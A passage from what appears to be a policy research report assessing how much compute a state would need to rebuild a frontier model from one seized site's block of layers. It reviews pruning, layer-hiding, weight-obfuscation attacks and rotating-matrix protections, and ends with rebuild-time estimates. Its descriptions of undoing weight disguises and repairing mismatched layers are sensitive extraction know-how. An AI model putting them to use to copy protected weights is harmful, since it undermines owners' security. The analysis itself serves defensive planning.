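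Both problems persisted in the models that had lost a quarter of their layers. Accuracy on the one-digit sums fell to an average of 29% across three models, and training on the intact models' answers restored only part of the lost accuracy. Llama came closest to its original score, with 50% compared with 60% before pruning. Shrestha and colleagues treat the single-layer tests only as a way to find likely failures.

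### Half the layers and 94 billion tokens

A version of NVIDIA's Minitron more closely matches the situation of a state that has seized a first site and has a larger budget for repair. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) removed layers 16 to 31 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained the remaining half on 94 billion tokens to match the intact model's probabilities for each token. They also made a model of the same size by narrowing all 32 layers, and gave it the same amount of training. The table gives scores in percent.

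| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Half the layers | All layers, narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| HellaSwag | 81.8 | 73.2 | 76.1 |
| MBPP | 42.3 | 30.7 | 32.4 |
| GSM8K | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 |

The model with half the layers kept 90% of its MMLU score but only 35% of its GSM8K score. The narrowed model did far better on GSM8K, so the loss of depth seems to have caused most of the decline in mathematical ability.

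Shrestha and colleagues trained the released half-depth model further with their own method. It reached 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, or 49% and 34% of the original scores. Accuracy on the one-digit sums had fallen from 58% to 13%, close to the 10% expected from picking a digit at random. They report that this ability did not return even after both rounds of training.

They call this evidence suggestive, because Minitron differs from their own models in the share of layers removed, how those layers were chosen, the data and the later training. The released version had also not been through the last stages of NVIDIA's process, which included training on mathematics and code. After those stages, Sreenivas and colleagues measured 71.1% on GSM8K, a mathematics test, compared with 83.8% for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama. The gap was wider on HumanEval, a programming test, where the scores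 were 42.7% and 72.6%. Training aimed at mathematics therefore recovered most of the mathematics score, but programming lagged behind. A state with the layers from only one of four sites would start with half as many as Minitron did.

### Which abilities depend on which layers

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero. Mathematics depended heavily on layers 15 and 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and on layer 23 in Qwen2.5 7B. Losing one of these layers cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. The same layers mattered in the original models and in versions given three different kinds of further training.

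If these two models were divided among four sites, Llama's critical layers would fall in the second and third quarters and Qwen's in the last. Song and colleagues found an even wider spread in Qwen3-8B, where removing layer 6, 23 or 35 sharply lowered GSM8K scores. Whichever block a state has seized, some of the layers it needs for mathematics are probably missing.

Other abilities depend more on the model's early layers. In Song and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B got worse at looking up an entry in a list of pairs, and at choosing a sensible ending for a story, only when the first few layers were missing. However, the story test was multiple choice, a format that tends to hide the importance of later layers.

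Factual recall has no critical layers. Nepal and colleagues found that removing any one layer lowered TriviaQA scores by at most 10% to 30%, apparently because many layers contribute. But recall can still be hard to restore when many layers are gone. Elhoushi and colleagues' half-depth models scored poorly on TriviaQA even after retraining. A state would have to teach the model the missing facts again from text, and rare facts probably take the most text to relearn.

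Wang, Wang and colleagues used a simple classifier to look for answers inside intact models. On two tests of knowledge, it could read the correct option from the residual stream in the middle and later layers, before the model had written anything. On two tests of reasoning, it did little better than always choosing the most common option, except in Qwen2.5 7B. They removed no layers, so their results show where an answer can be read but not which layers produce it.

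### Reasoning that loops or never finishes

Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and their accuracy normally rises when they are allowed to write more. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that removing only a few layers eliminates this benefit. Qwen3-8B mostly kept it with one layer removed but lost it with two or three, while s1.1-7B was badly affected after losing just one. MMLU scores fell only gradually.

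Many of the pruned models repeated themselves. On a set of competition problems, the share of s1.1-7B's answers that contained the same long phrase at least ten times rose from 30% to 83% after one layer was removed. Further training on worked solutions ended nearly all of this repetition, but the reasoning remained poor, so a check for repetition alone would have wrongly suggested that the repair had succeeded. In one case, the model had been repeating a line about the number 17, which was the right starting point. After the training, it stopped repeating the line but confidently gave a wrong answer based on 11. Even after training on 10,000 worked solutions, the pruned Qwen3-8B fell further behind the intact model as both were allowed to reason at greater length.

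Some failures to finish are much less serious because the model has already produced the correct answer. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set 60% of the individual weights inside the layers of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to zero, rather than removing whole layers. They then tested it on problems that the intact model had solved. The pruned model gave a wrong answer to 5.4% of them and failed to finish on 16.8%. About 41% of the unfinished attempts already contained the correct answer, usually near the beginning.

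Nguyen and colleagues got a thinned model to finish more of its attempts by adding one fixed vector to its residual stream, without retraining. They used correct solutions from the intact model to build the vector, but the result still suggests that some apparent losses of reasoning are easy to repair. The thinned model still had all its layers, so this might not hold for a model that has lost whole layers.

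### Whether more training would bring the abilities back

The obvious objection to these results is that the repairs were tiny. Shrestha and colleagues trained on about 108,000 worked answers from GSM8K, counting repeats, which is probably a few tens of millions of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion tokens, and even Minitron's 94 billion are 0.6% of that. A state at the first site of the reference model could train on 1.8 trillion tokens and still have a rebuild ratio of 0.1. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that recovery is impossible, and Wang, Lyu and colleagues say that large-scale retraining might restore what their fine-tuning did not.

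Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the objection in *SlimQwen*. They cut an 80-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to 23 billion by removing the last quarter of its layers, narrowing the rest and reducing the number of experts. They retrained it on roughly 400 billion tokens. They compared starting from inherited weights with starting from random ones, and training on ordinary text alone with training that also imitated the original model. Scores are in percent, and EvalPlus is a programming test.

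| Test | Original | Random start, imitating original | Inherited start, text only | Inherited start, imitating original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.2 | 65.1 | 72.8 | 75.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 62.9 | 34.5 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| GSM8K | 90.1 | 73.4 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| EvalPlus | 74.1 | 58.7 | 67.1 | 69.3 |

The text-only column is the closest to a state's position. That model kept about 90% of the original's scores in mathematics and programming, 85% on MMLU and 77% on MMLU-Pro. With this much training, reasoning recovered more fully than knowledge, the reverse of the pattern after small repairs. The remaining gap may reflect only the new model's smaller size. But that model began with three quarters of the original's layers, three times as many as the one quarter a state would have.

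Removing fewer layers makes recovery easier still. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes how NVIDIA cut a 62-layer model to 56 layers and narrowed it. NVIDIA then trained the smaller model to imitate the original on more than 100 billion tokens, followed by reinforcement learning. The smaller model was then comparable to the original on most tests. In short trials of 6 billion tokens, average accuracy on reasoning tests was 51.5% with 56 layers and 44.9% with 52.

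Healing with little training does not restore reasoning, since it failed even in models that had kept three quarters of their layers and learned from the intact version. The experiments don't show whether the missing abilities would return after a trillion tokens of training. They also don't show how many tokens a single quarter of a model would need, because none of them started from so little.

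### What to measure before calling a model rebuilt

An assessor needs the original model's scores on the same tests, with the same prompts and scoring, and probably only the project can supply them. The rebuilt model should match those scores on every kind of test, since an average can hide a lost ability. Before accepting a claim, the assessor should require:

- **Written mathematics and working code.** The model should solve new problems in full, and the assessor should run its programs. Simple sums and bracket matching make a quick first check: failing them is enough to reject the claim, but passing them proves little.
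- **Accuracy at several lengths of reasoning.** Scores should rise with extra room to think as much as the original's did. The assessor should count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones, because they may be cheap to fix.
- **Factual questions without options.** These should include obscure facts, and the state should not have seen the questions during the rebuild.
- **Multiple-choice scores with guessing subtracted.** Some questions should have the correct option replaced by "none of the above".
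- **The same training without the held block.** A model built with the same data and compute from random weights, or from a donor alone, shows how much the seized layers contributed.
- **All the compute used.** The total should include failed attempts and any reinforcement learning needed to reach the final scores.

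## Which divisions leave a seized part least useful

A joint project can choose how many sites to use, which layers each site holds, and whether those layers are consecutive or scattered, but it can't choose which sites a state will seize. It can also keep changing the weights at the boundaries between blocks, so that blocks seized at different times no longer fit together.

### How many sites, and how large the first should be

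Splitting a model across more sites leaves less of it at each one. If a state freezes a seized block that makes up a share h of the model and trains everything else, the compute per token is 1 − 2h/3 of full training when the block comes from the first site and 1 − h/3 when it comes from any other. These figures are 67% and 83% with two equal sites, 83% and 92% with four, and 92% and 96% with eight. Going beyond four sites therefore adds little protection per token.

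The number of training tokens a seized block saves probably matters more, and it may not shrink in proportion to the block. Sanyal and colleagues saved about half of the training steps when they reused half of a parent model, and 35% to 40% when they reused a quarter. More sites also mean more host governments, any of which might seize its share. If pairs of allies host neighbouring sites and pool their blocks, eight sites protect the model no better than four.

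If the sites hold equal shares of the layers, a state that seizes the first site needs the least compute to rebuild the rest, because no gradient has to pass through the layers it holds. The project could offset this by putting fewer layers there. With 14 of the reference model's 100 layers at the first site and 28 or 29 at each of the others, a state would need about 90% of full training compute per token whichever site it seized. The most trusted partner should host the first site, because it also has the embedding and its layers are probably the hardest to replace. The last site matters less if late layers are as poor a starting point for rebuilding as they were in GPT-2.

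### Hiding two layers out of eighty

*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of early and late layers. It tests which layers a company should hide when it installs a model on a customer's machines but doesn't want to give the model away. The company keeps a few layers in secure hardware and leaves the others readable. The attacker in these tests therefore has all but a small part of the model, while a state that seized one site would have only a small part.

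The attacker also knows the design of the missing layers and can query the complete model. The attacker fills the gap with randomly initialized layers and trains the rebuilt model on the complete model's answers. The main attack used 51,000 examples, half exam questions and half general instructions. The table shows scores in percent for copies of the 80-layer Llama 2 70B.

| Test | Original | First two layers hidden | Last two layers hidden | All layers hidden |
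|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (two options) | 80.7 | 50.5 | 79.1 | 50.8 |
| MMLU (four options) | 63.1 | 23.2 | 63.6 | 23.0 |
| TriviaQA | 73.5 | 0.0 | 52.7 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 53.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval | 25.0 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 0.0 |

Across all the tests, the copy kept on average 21.7% of the original's score with the first two layers hidden, 74.9% with the last two hidden and 22.6% with everything hidden. The two low figures match the scores expected from guessing on multiple-choice questions. Both of those attacks therefore failed completely, but this doesn't show that two layers would take as much compute to rebuild as all 80.

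The attacks also used very little data, at most 26 million tokens (51,000 examples of up to 512 tokens each). Huang and colleagues tried up to 500,000 examples, but only on the 7-billion-parameter version. The copy's average rose from 25.3% to 25.8% with the first layer hidden, and from 86.5% to 96.9% with the last layer hidden. Even 500,000 examples contain at most 256 million tokens, and a state that accepted a rebuild ratio of 0.1 at the first site could train on about 7,000 times as many. But that state could not query the complete model, whereas the attacker in these tests did so throughout.

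Another version of the attack trained the new layers to reproduce the hidden layers' output vectors, much as a state with recorded traffic might. This did no better when the first two layers of the 70-billion-parameter model were hidden. This version also used little text, so the result is weak evidence that recordings would not help.

Starting from random weights was a further handicap. When Huang and colleagues hid only the 17th of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B, the copy scored 43.2% on MMLU, close to the original's 45.8%, but only 0.3% on TriviaQA, where the original scored 57.2%. When Nepal and colleagues switched off single layers in similar models and made no repairs, TriviaQA scores fell by 30% at most. An attacker would probably have done far better by leaving the layer out than by replacing it with one that started from random weights. This objection is weaker for the first layers,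 because every pruning study found that leaving those out does severe damage.

The depth at which hiding a layer stops working varied between models, so a project would have to test its own. In Llama 2 7B, hiding any one layer before about the 14th kept the rebuilt copy performing near the level of guessing. In Mistral 7B, the change came at about the 24th layer. In Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, only hiding the first pair of layers gave full protection. In OPT-350M, a much smaller model, hiding middle layers worked best.

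Huang and colleagues propose a quick way to compare divisions, which is to put random weights in place of the hidden layers and measure the loss before any training. In four of the models, a higher starting loss went with a worse copy, and the correlation between starting loss and the copy's average score was between −0.92 and −0.98. In OPT-350M it was only −0.33. The test would take a project very little computation, but the starting loss predicts the outcome of a brief attack, and a state could train for much longer.

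### The theorem about early layers

Huang and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why early layers matter more. Each token's vector can be split into a part that is the same at every position in the text and a part particular to its own position. Attention averages over positions. In their simplified network, each layer adds such an average to the existing vectors, which doubles the common part but multiplies the particular part by at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1. An error that enters the common part at an early layer therefore has many later layers in which to grow. If it enters early enough, it overwhelms everything else, and every position ends up with the same vector. The critical depth, as a fraction of the whole network, is

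α* = log₂[2 / (1 + β)].

If β is 0.5, for example, α* is about 0.42, so the output collapses if the attacker gets any layer in the first 42% of the network wrong. For later layers, the theorem shows only that the output doesn't collapse for some networks and inputs, whatever weights the attacker recovers.

The simplified network differs greatly from a real model. It has infinitely many layers, with attention but no feed-forward networks. Only one layer is hidden, the attacker has exact copies of the others, and the theorem treats the recovered weights as a random draw, however long the attacker trained them. By the same calculation, the common part also doubles at every layer of the intact network, so the intact network would collapse too on almost any input, which real models don't do. The theorem illustrates how early errors can spread, but the case for protecting early layers rests on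 the experiments.

### When the missing layers have a public relative

An attacker who has a good substitute for the hidden layers does not need random weights. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested image classifiers made by training public models further on private data. Part of each classifier sat in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read. Running a whole network there can make it up to 50 times slower, so developers shield only part of it.

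The attacker made a copy of the private model by swapping its exposed layers into the public model and training the result on a small number of the private model's answers. The table compares this copy's accuracy with that of a copy made when the whole classifier was shielded, averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

| Shielded part | Accuracy of the copy, relative to full shielding |
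|---|---|
| First four layers | 4.03 times |
| Last layer | 3.92 times |
| The largest 1% of weights | 3.91 times |
| A random 20% of layers | 3.76 times |
| Nothing | 4.28 times |

Here, hiding the first layers protected the model slightly less than hiding the last one, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found, probably because the public model's early layers were already close to the hidden ones. The position of the missing layers matters much less if the attacker can get near copies of them. Near copies were also available for Llama 2 70B, because Huang and colleagues attacked the chat version and Meta has published the base version from which it made that model. An attacker could probably have defeated the protection at once by using the base version's first two layers.

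*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, reports 3.85 to 4.56 times for the partial schemes and 4.57 times with nothing shielded. As a remedy, including for language models, it proposes dividing the model before the private training begins. Developers leave a public model exposed, add small private pieces, and train only those pieces on the private data. A frontier project can't copy this, because nearly all of its layers are valuable and each site must hold some of them. But it can start from random weights instead of an open-weight model and avoid publishing early versions.

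Disguising exposed weights has worked poorly when a related model is public. Zhang and colleagues tested a scheme that shuffles and transforms the weights, and an attacker using the public model as a guide recovered 95% of them. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes ArrowMatch, an attack that undoes shuffling and rescaling by matching each disguised column to its counterpart in a public model. The ArrowCloak scheme added a shared mask to prevent this, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack that breaks it too.

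### Changing the weights at the boundaries

Unextractable Protocol Models, the scheme from Pluralis Research, also disguise weights with matrices, but they keep changing the disguise. Long and colleagues designed the scheme so that a participant who copies every stage by repeatedly rejoining under new names cannot fit the copies together.

Let V be the last weight matrix before a boundary and U the first one after it. One site generates a random invertible matrix T and sends T and its inverse to the neighbouring site. The site holding V replaces it with VT, and the site holding U replaces it with T⁻¹U. Both then delete T. The model's output stays the same because VT × T⁻¹U = VU. A little later, the sites repeat the procedure with a new matrix.

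In a two-number example, let V = [1 2; 0 1] and U = [1 0; 1 1], where semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.

1. The vector (1, 1) arrives at V, which turns it into (1, 3). U turns that into (4, 3), the correct output.
2. The sites choose T = [0 1; −1 0], whose inverse is [0 −1; 1 0]. The new tables are VT = [−2 1; −1 0] and T⁻¹U = [−1 −1; 1 0]. The vector crossing the boundary is now (−3, 1), and the output is still (4, 3).
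3. The sites then choose a second matrix, [0 1; 1 0], which swaps the two numbers. The table after the boundary becomes [1 0; −1 −1].
4. An attacker who copied the first site after step 2 and the second site after step 3 sends (−3, 1) into the newest table and gets (−4, −1), which is wrong.

The attacker could repair the join by applying the second matrix to the vector at the boundary, but the sites have deleted that matrix. In a transformer, part of the residual stream bypasses each layer's weights, so the scheme adds matrices on that path. As a result, some weights in every stage depend on both of its boundaries, and a stage works only with neighbouring stages from about the same time.

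The scheme adds little overhead. With a 1-billion-parameter model and a new matrix every 30 seconds, Long and colleagues measured about 3% more delay, 0.1% more traffic and 10% more processor memory. Training with a new matrix every 100 steps took 1.6% longer and used less than 1% more memory. After 10,000 changes at full numerical precision, perplexity had moved by less than 0.01. Lower precision required an accurate master copy of the weights on disk. All the tests ran on single machines. Training also requires a compatible optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Long and colleagues used Muon because Adam, the usual choice, keeps averages of squared gradients that can't be converted when the matrices change.

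### How far to trust the 60% figure

Long and colleagues tested how useful mismatched stages are by treating every layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a separate stage and putting a mismatch at every boundary. The assembled model began with a perplexity above 60,000, no better than random weights. They trained all of it on web text until its perplexity reached 20, which took at least 60% of the compute that a model with random starting weights needed to reach the same level. The result was similar for Meta's published weights and for weights the researchers had trained themselves.

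The ratio is below the goal of 1 that Long set in 2024. Long and colleagues argue that even a ratio of 0.1 would keep out individuals and small groups, but a state might well have the resources to overcome it.

The 60% figure sets neither a lower nor an upper bound for a state that holds one site. The state's task should be harder than this attacker's because the state lacks three quarters of the layers, while the attacker had all of them. Long and colleagues mention the problem the state actually faces, keeping the seized part fixed and training the rest, but they don't estimate the resources needed.

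The target was also modest. Training from random weights took fewer than 20 billion tokens to reach a perplexity of 20, and 60% of that run is less than 1/750 of the 9 trillion tokens Meta used to train the original. Meta's own model has a perplexity of about 19 on this web text, while a model trained from random weights on 20 billion tokens of the same text reached 17. We therefore can't use perplexity on this text to tell whether the repaired model had regained what Meta's model learned from the other 99.8% of its training. When Long and colleagues lowered the target perplexity to 17, the repair took about 80% of the compute of a fresh start. The mismatched layers may save even less compute as the target gets harder, although two points are too few to establish a trend.

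An attacker may be able to repair the model with less compute. Long and colleagues retrained every weight, but one correct matrix at each boundary would fix the model exactly. For 15 boundaries in a model 2,048 numbers wide, those matrices contain about 63 million numbers, roughly a twentieth of the model. An attacker could freeze the layers and train only the matrices, as researchers do in stitching experiments. Training might fail to find 15 of them at once, but a model divided among four sites has only three boundaries. Long and colleagues also note that with few mismatches, the best learning rate was closer to the one for ordinary fine-tuning, which may mean such a model is easier to repair. They published results only for many mismatches.

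If a related model is public, an attacker may not need to train the matrices. The attacker could instead estimate the matrix by least squares, comparing a transformed weight table with the same table in the public model. This is an inference from the attacks on other disguises, and it would work only if the two models were closely related.

For a project between governments, the main benefit of changing the matrices would come after a first seizure. If one state seized its site in March and another seized a neighbouring site in June, their blocks would not fit together, provided the project had kept running and changing its matrices in between. This protection depends heavily on the sites deleting the matrices, because both sites at a boundary see each new one. The second state could have secretly kept a running product of them, which would let it undo all the matrix changes since March,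 though not any further training of the layers.

The scheme does little against a state that seizes one site and works alone. The 25 layers it seizes all date from the same moment and fit one another perfectly. The state has to train new layers to use the seized block's code, whatever it is, and a randomly transformed code should be about as easy to learn as the original. The changes would mainly hinder a state that wanted to attach layers from a related model without first fitting a map between the two models' codes.

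### One unbroken run or scattered layers

A project could also assign its layers to four sites in rotation, so that the first site holds layers 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 97, and no site holds two consecutive layers. This may help a state that seizes one site more than giving each site an unbroken run would, even though it looks safer. This is an inference, since none of these studies compares the two divisions at equal size.

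If the seized layers are scattered, the state has to fill many short gaps instead of one or two long ones, and nearly every gap has original layers on both sides. It could start the missing layers as averages of their neighbours, which it couldn't do if it had seized an unbroken block. It could also put a trained matrix in each gap. And it would have layers from every depth of the model, so it would be less likely to miss a whole stage of processing. Pruning tests by Su and colleagues also found that, without repair, a model's performance fell less when the removed layers were spread out. However, they removed less than half of each model, and a site in this division would lack 75%.

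The best argument for scattering is that it separates layers that learned to work together. An unbroken block of 25 layers keeps the 24 original joins between them, while a scattered set keeps none. Tamkin and colleagues shuffled BERT's layers, and their results suggest that these joins matter a great deal. But shuffling also moved layers to the wrong depth, whereas scattered layers would stay at their original depth. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, hiding a random 20% of layers gave slightly more protection than the other partial schemes, but it also hid far more layers.

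Scattering the layers would raise the state's compute per token at the first site from 83% to 91% of full training, because gradients would have to pass through nearly all the held layers. It would burden the project itself much more. Text would cross 99 site boundaries if the layers were dealt out one at a time, compared with three if they were split into four unbroken blocks, so traffic between countries would grow 33-fold. Every crossing would also add delay.

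The better default is therefore to give each site an unbroken block of layers, with no site holding both the first and last layers of the model. A project that wanted firmer evidence could test each pattern of division on a small model. It would keep a quarter of the layers in that pattern, train new layers around them on the same text, and count the training tokens each version needs to match the original.

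## Estimating the compute for a frontier-sized model

An assessor can estimate how long a rebuild would take from the layers the state holds, the target it sets, the amount of text it must still train on, the compute needed per token and the machines it controls. The amount of text matters most and is the hardest to estimate, because the only measurements come from models hundreds of times smaller than the reference model.

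### The calculation

1. Find what share h of the model's parameters the state holds, and whether its block begins with the first layer.
2. Choose a target, such as the original model's loss or its scores on a set of tests.
3. Set t, the number of tokens the state needs to reach that target, as a fraction of the original training tokens.
4. Multiply t by c, the compute per token relative to full training. If the state freezes its block, c is 1 − 2h/3 for a first site and 1 − h/3 for any other. If it trains every layer, c is 1. The product is the rebuild ratio, R = c × t.
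5. Multiply R by the original training compute, then divide by the compute the state can use in a day.

If the state's machines amount to a share s of the original cluster and run equally efficiently, the last step becomes

days = R × (length of the original run in days) / s.

Suppose a state seizes the first site of the reference model, freezes the block and needs half of the original tokens. The rebuild then takes 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.42 of the original run's compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the original run took 100 days and the state has only the quarter of the cluster at its own site, the rebuild takes 0.42 × 100 / 0.25, or about 167 days. The whole cluster would be about 10,500 H100 processors, of which the state would have about 2,600.

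If a last site's layers are worth no more than random weights, the ratio is 1, and the same machines need 400 days.

The table adds some other cases. In the last two rows, allied states pool neighbouring sites and also pool the machines there.

| Held block | Token fraction | Rebuild ratio | Operations | Days | Basis for the token fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 167 | GPT-2 models that inherited half of a parent's layers |
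| First site | 0.62 | 0.52 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 207 | GPT-2 models built from a parent's first quarter |
| Middle site | 0.75 | 0.69 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 275 | A guess |
| Last site | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 400 | GPT-2 models given late layers with collapsed attention |
| First two sites | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 67 | As for the first row |
| First three sites | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 7 | Pruned models that kept about three quarters of their layers |

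The figures for the first and last sites rest mainly on the Inheritune experiments. In another of those experiments, which bears on the last site, Sanyal and colleagues started half-depth versions of GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large from collapsed late layers. After 10,000 steps, both performed about as well as models started from random weights. Starting them from the parent's first half made them learn much faster. But modern models have fewer completely collapsed layers than GPT-2, so a ratio of 1 may overstate the protection at the last site.

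The figure for three sites is also partly a guess. Tang and colleagues removed the last quarter of a model's layers, shrank the rest, and then recovered most of the model's scores by training it on roughly 400 billion tokens. That is about 3% of the reference model's 15 trillion tokens. The table allows 10% because the state wants to recover everything.

### How much each input matters

The next table varies the share of the model that the state holds and the amount of text it needs. Each cell gives two ratios, the first for a block that starts at the first layer and the second for any other block. The state freezes its block in every case.

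| Share held | 10% of tokens | 25% of tokens | 50% of tokens | 100% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.08, 0.09 | 0.21, 0.23 | 0.42, 0.46 | 0.83, 0.92 |
| One half | 0.07, 0.08 | 0.17, 0.21 | 0.33, 0.42 | 0.67, 0.83 |
| Three quarters | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.25, 0.38 | 0.50, 0.75 |

Tripling the share held lowers the ratio by at most 40% if the state needs the same amount of text. Raising the token fraction from 10% to 100% increases the ratio tenfold. A larger block matters mainly because it probably also lowers the token fraction, which is why the case with three sites looks much worse for the project than the case with one.

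The target also has a large effect. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained models of up to a billion parameters from scratch and fitted their loss with

L = 10.4 / D^0.092 + 10.1 / N^0.105 + 0.04,

where D is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. If the formula still holds for a model 400 times larger, the reference model could reach a perplexity 5% above its final value with 45% of its training text, and a perplexity 10% above it with 22%. The last few per cent of quality take most of the compute.

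A state that accepted 5% higher perplexity might therefore finish its first-site rebuild in 75 days instead of 167. But it could train a new model to that standard with 45% of the original compute, so accepting a weaker model doesn't make the seized block more valuable.

A target based on written mathematics or working code may need a higher token fraction than one based on loss, because those abilities recover more slowly after layers are removed. The token fractions in the single-site scenarios come from loss curves, so they may be too low for a state that wants to recover all of the model's abilities.

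### Treating trained weights as extra text

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss changes with its size, its data and its compute. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, extended them to models that start from trained weights. They trained models on Python code, starting some from random weights and others from models trained on ordinary text. They then asked how much more Python a model with random weights would need to do as well as a pretrained model of the same size. They call this amount the effective data transferred, and it follows

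D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β.

D_F is the amount of Python the pretrained model was then trained on, and N is its number of parameters. For models first trained on ordinary text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38, with data counted in characters. For one 40-million-parameter model trained on 300,000 characters of Python, the earlier training on text was worth about 1,000 times that much additional Python.

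If a state trains on ten times as much new data, D_T grows only 1.5-fold, so the inherited weights account for a smaller share of what the model has learned. But D_T grows 2.4-fold with ten times as many parameters, so inherited weights are worth more in larger models.

This law fits only when new data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of the data needed to bring a model within about 1% of its best possible loss. When they had plenty of Python, the smallest pretrained models ended up worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. They call this ossification, meaning that the earlier training had left the weights in a configuration from which the model had trouble recovering. A state with trillions of tokens has far more data than the formula covers, so it can't use these coefficients.

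The idea of equivalent data is still useful. If a held block is worth D_T tokens and the original run used D, then

t = 1 − D_T / D.

At a token fraction of one half, 25 layers of the 100-layer reference model are worth as much as training the whole model on 7.5 trillion tokens. That seems like a lot for a quarter of the layers.

The GPT-2 results suggest a lower value. In those experiments, inheriting layers saved roughly as much compute as training them had originally taken. The first quarter of a parent's layers accounted for a quarter of the compute in its 100,000 training steps, or the equivalent of 25,000 parent steps. Starting from those layers saved a half-depth model about 50,000 to 65,000 steps. Each of its steps took half as much compute as a parent step, so it saved the equivalent of 25,000 to 32,500 parent steps. Models that inherited half of their parent's layers also saved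 about as much compute as those layers had originally taken to train.

If a first site's block likewise saves between a quarter and a third of the original training, t is about 0.67 to 0.75. With the block frozen, the ratio is 0.56 to 0.63, and the rebuild takes 225 to 250 days. The ratio of 0.42 is a favourable case for the state because it comes from applying the percentage saved in a small reconstruction to a much larger one. Sanyal and colleagues turned nine layers into 18, whereas the state must turn 25 into 100.

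### Why the saving may change with scale

Liew and Kato measured how the value of reused weights depends on how long the first model trained. In more than 450 runs, they trained a base model on D₁ tokens and then trained it on another D₂. In the second stage, some models continued on code or mathematics, and others grew larger first. One of the growth methods was layer stacking, which here doubled the number of layers. The final loss followed

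L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E.

A longer first stage gives the second stage a better start, but it makes the exponent on D₂ smaller, so the model improves more slowly from there. With the coefficients for stacking, the exponent is about 0.050 after a first stage of 10 billion tokens and 0.028 after 15 trillion. Ten times as much second-stage text lowers the part of the loss that depends on data by about 11% after the shorter first stage and 6% after the longer one, compared with 19% for a model trained from scratch.

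This can eliminate a large saving. If a base model with 100 billion parameters has trained on 5 trillion tokens and its layers are then doubled, by the fitted formula it needs about 2 trillion more tokens to match a 200-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 5 trillion, a saving of more than half. If the base model and the from-scratch model each train on 15 trillion tokens instead, the enlarged model needs about 20 trillion more, so training from scratch takes fewer tokens.

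Liew and Kato put the break-even point for a base of 100 billion parameters at 13 trillion tokens. For a base of 200 billion, which would reach the reference model's size when doubled, their approximation gives 8.4 trillion. The reference model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If their law applied to the seized layers, even a first site's block would save no compute, and its ratio would be 1.

That result is unreliable because the largest base model in the experiments had only a billion parameters, and small changes in the rounded coefficients move the break-even point a long way. The law also predicts that, with enough second-stage text, a base with less first-stage training will end up ahead of one with more. Liew and Kato looked for this in longer runs and found no clear evidence. When they enlarged bases of half a billion parameters and trained each on 258 billion more tokens, the one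 with the most first-stage training still finished slightly ahead, with a loss of 2.162 against 2.166 for the one with the least.

Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, found a similar limit when they widened trained models instead of adding layers. They compared the widened models with new models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Starting from trained weights was most reliable when the model doubled in size. The advantage shrank with greater growth and disappeared beyond a certain factor. It was largest with at most 20 training tokens per parameter.

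A state at the first site would need to grow the model fourfold, and the reference model was trained on 37.5 tokens per parameter. The full-depth GPT-2 XLarge was trained on only about nine. Inheritune's savings were therefore measured under conditions in which reused weights tend to help most.

The starting procedure also matters. Mallik and colleagues got their best results when they multiplied the inherited weights by 0.4, filled the new positions with zeros and added random noise. This changed the model's initial output, but it worked better than an older method designed to preserve that output. *μpscaling small models* (2026) instead duplicates weights so that the wider model computes the same function, and adjusts the learning rate to match. A state could try several such methods on small models before committing its cluster, although it would have to adapt them to a block with missing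 neighbours.

The saving could also be larger at frontier scale than in these experiments. Hernandez and colleagues saw ossification in their smallest models and thought large ones might behave differently. Their exponent for model size also suggests a larger saving for large models. In the longest comparison of inherited and random layers, by McLeish and colleagues, the inherited layers were still ahead when training stopped.

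A seized block might also have an advantage over the small base model in Liew and Kato's experiments, because its layers were trained as part of a 400-billion-parameter model. They already have the right width and have learned to work at their place in a deep stack, whereas Liew and Kato's base had to be turned into a larger model. But their base was complete, with an embedding, an output head and no gaps. Nobody has measured which difference matters more.

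For now, the estimate should be a range rather than a single figure. For a first site, the evidence is consistent with token fractions from 0.5 to 1, which give ratios from about 0.4 to 1. When the state holds only a quarter of the model, none of the experiments gives good support for a fraction much below 0.5, but none is large enough to rule it out.

### Current training runs and clusters

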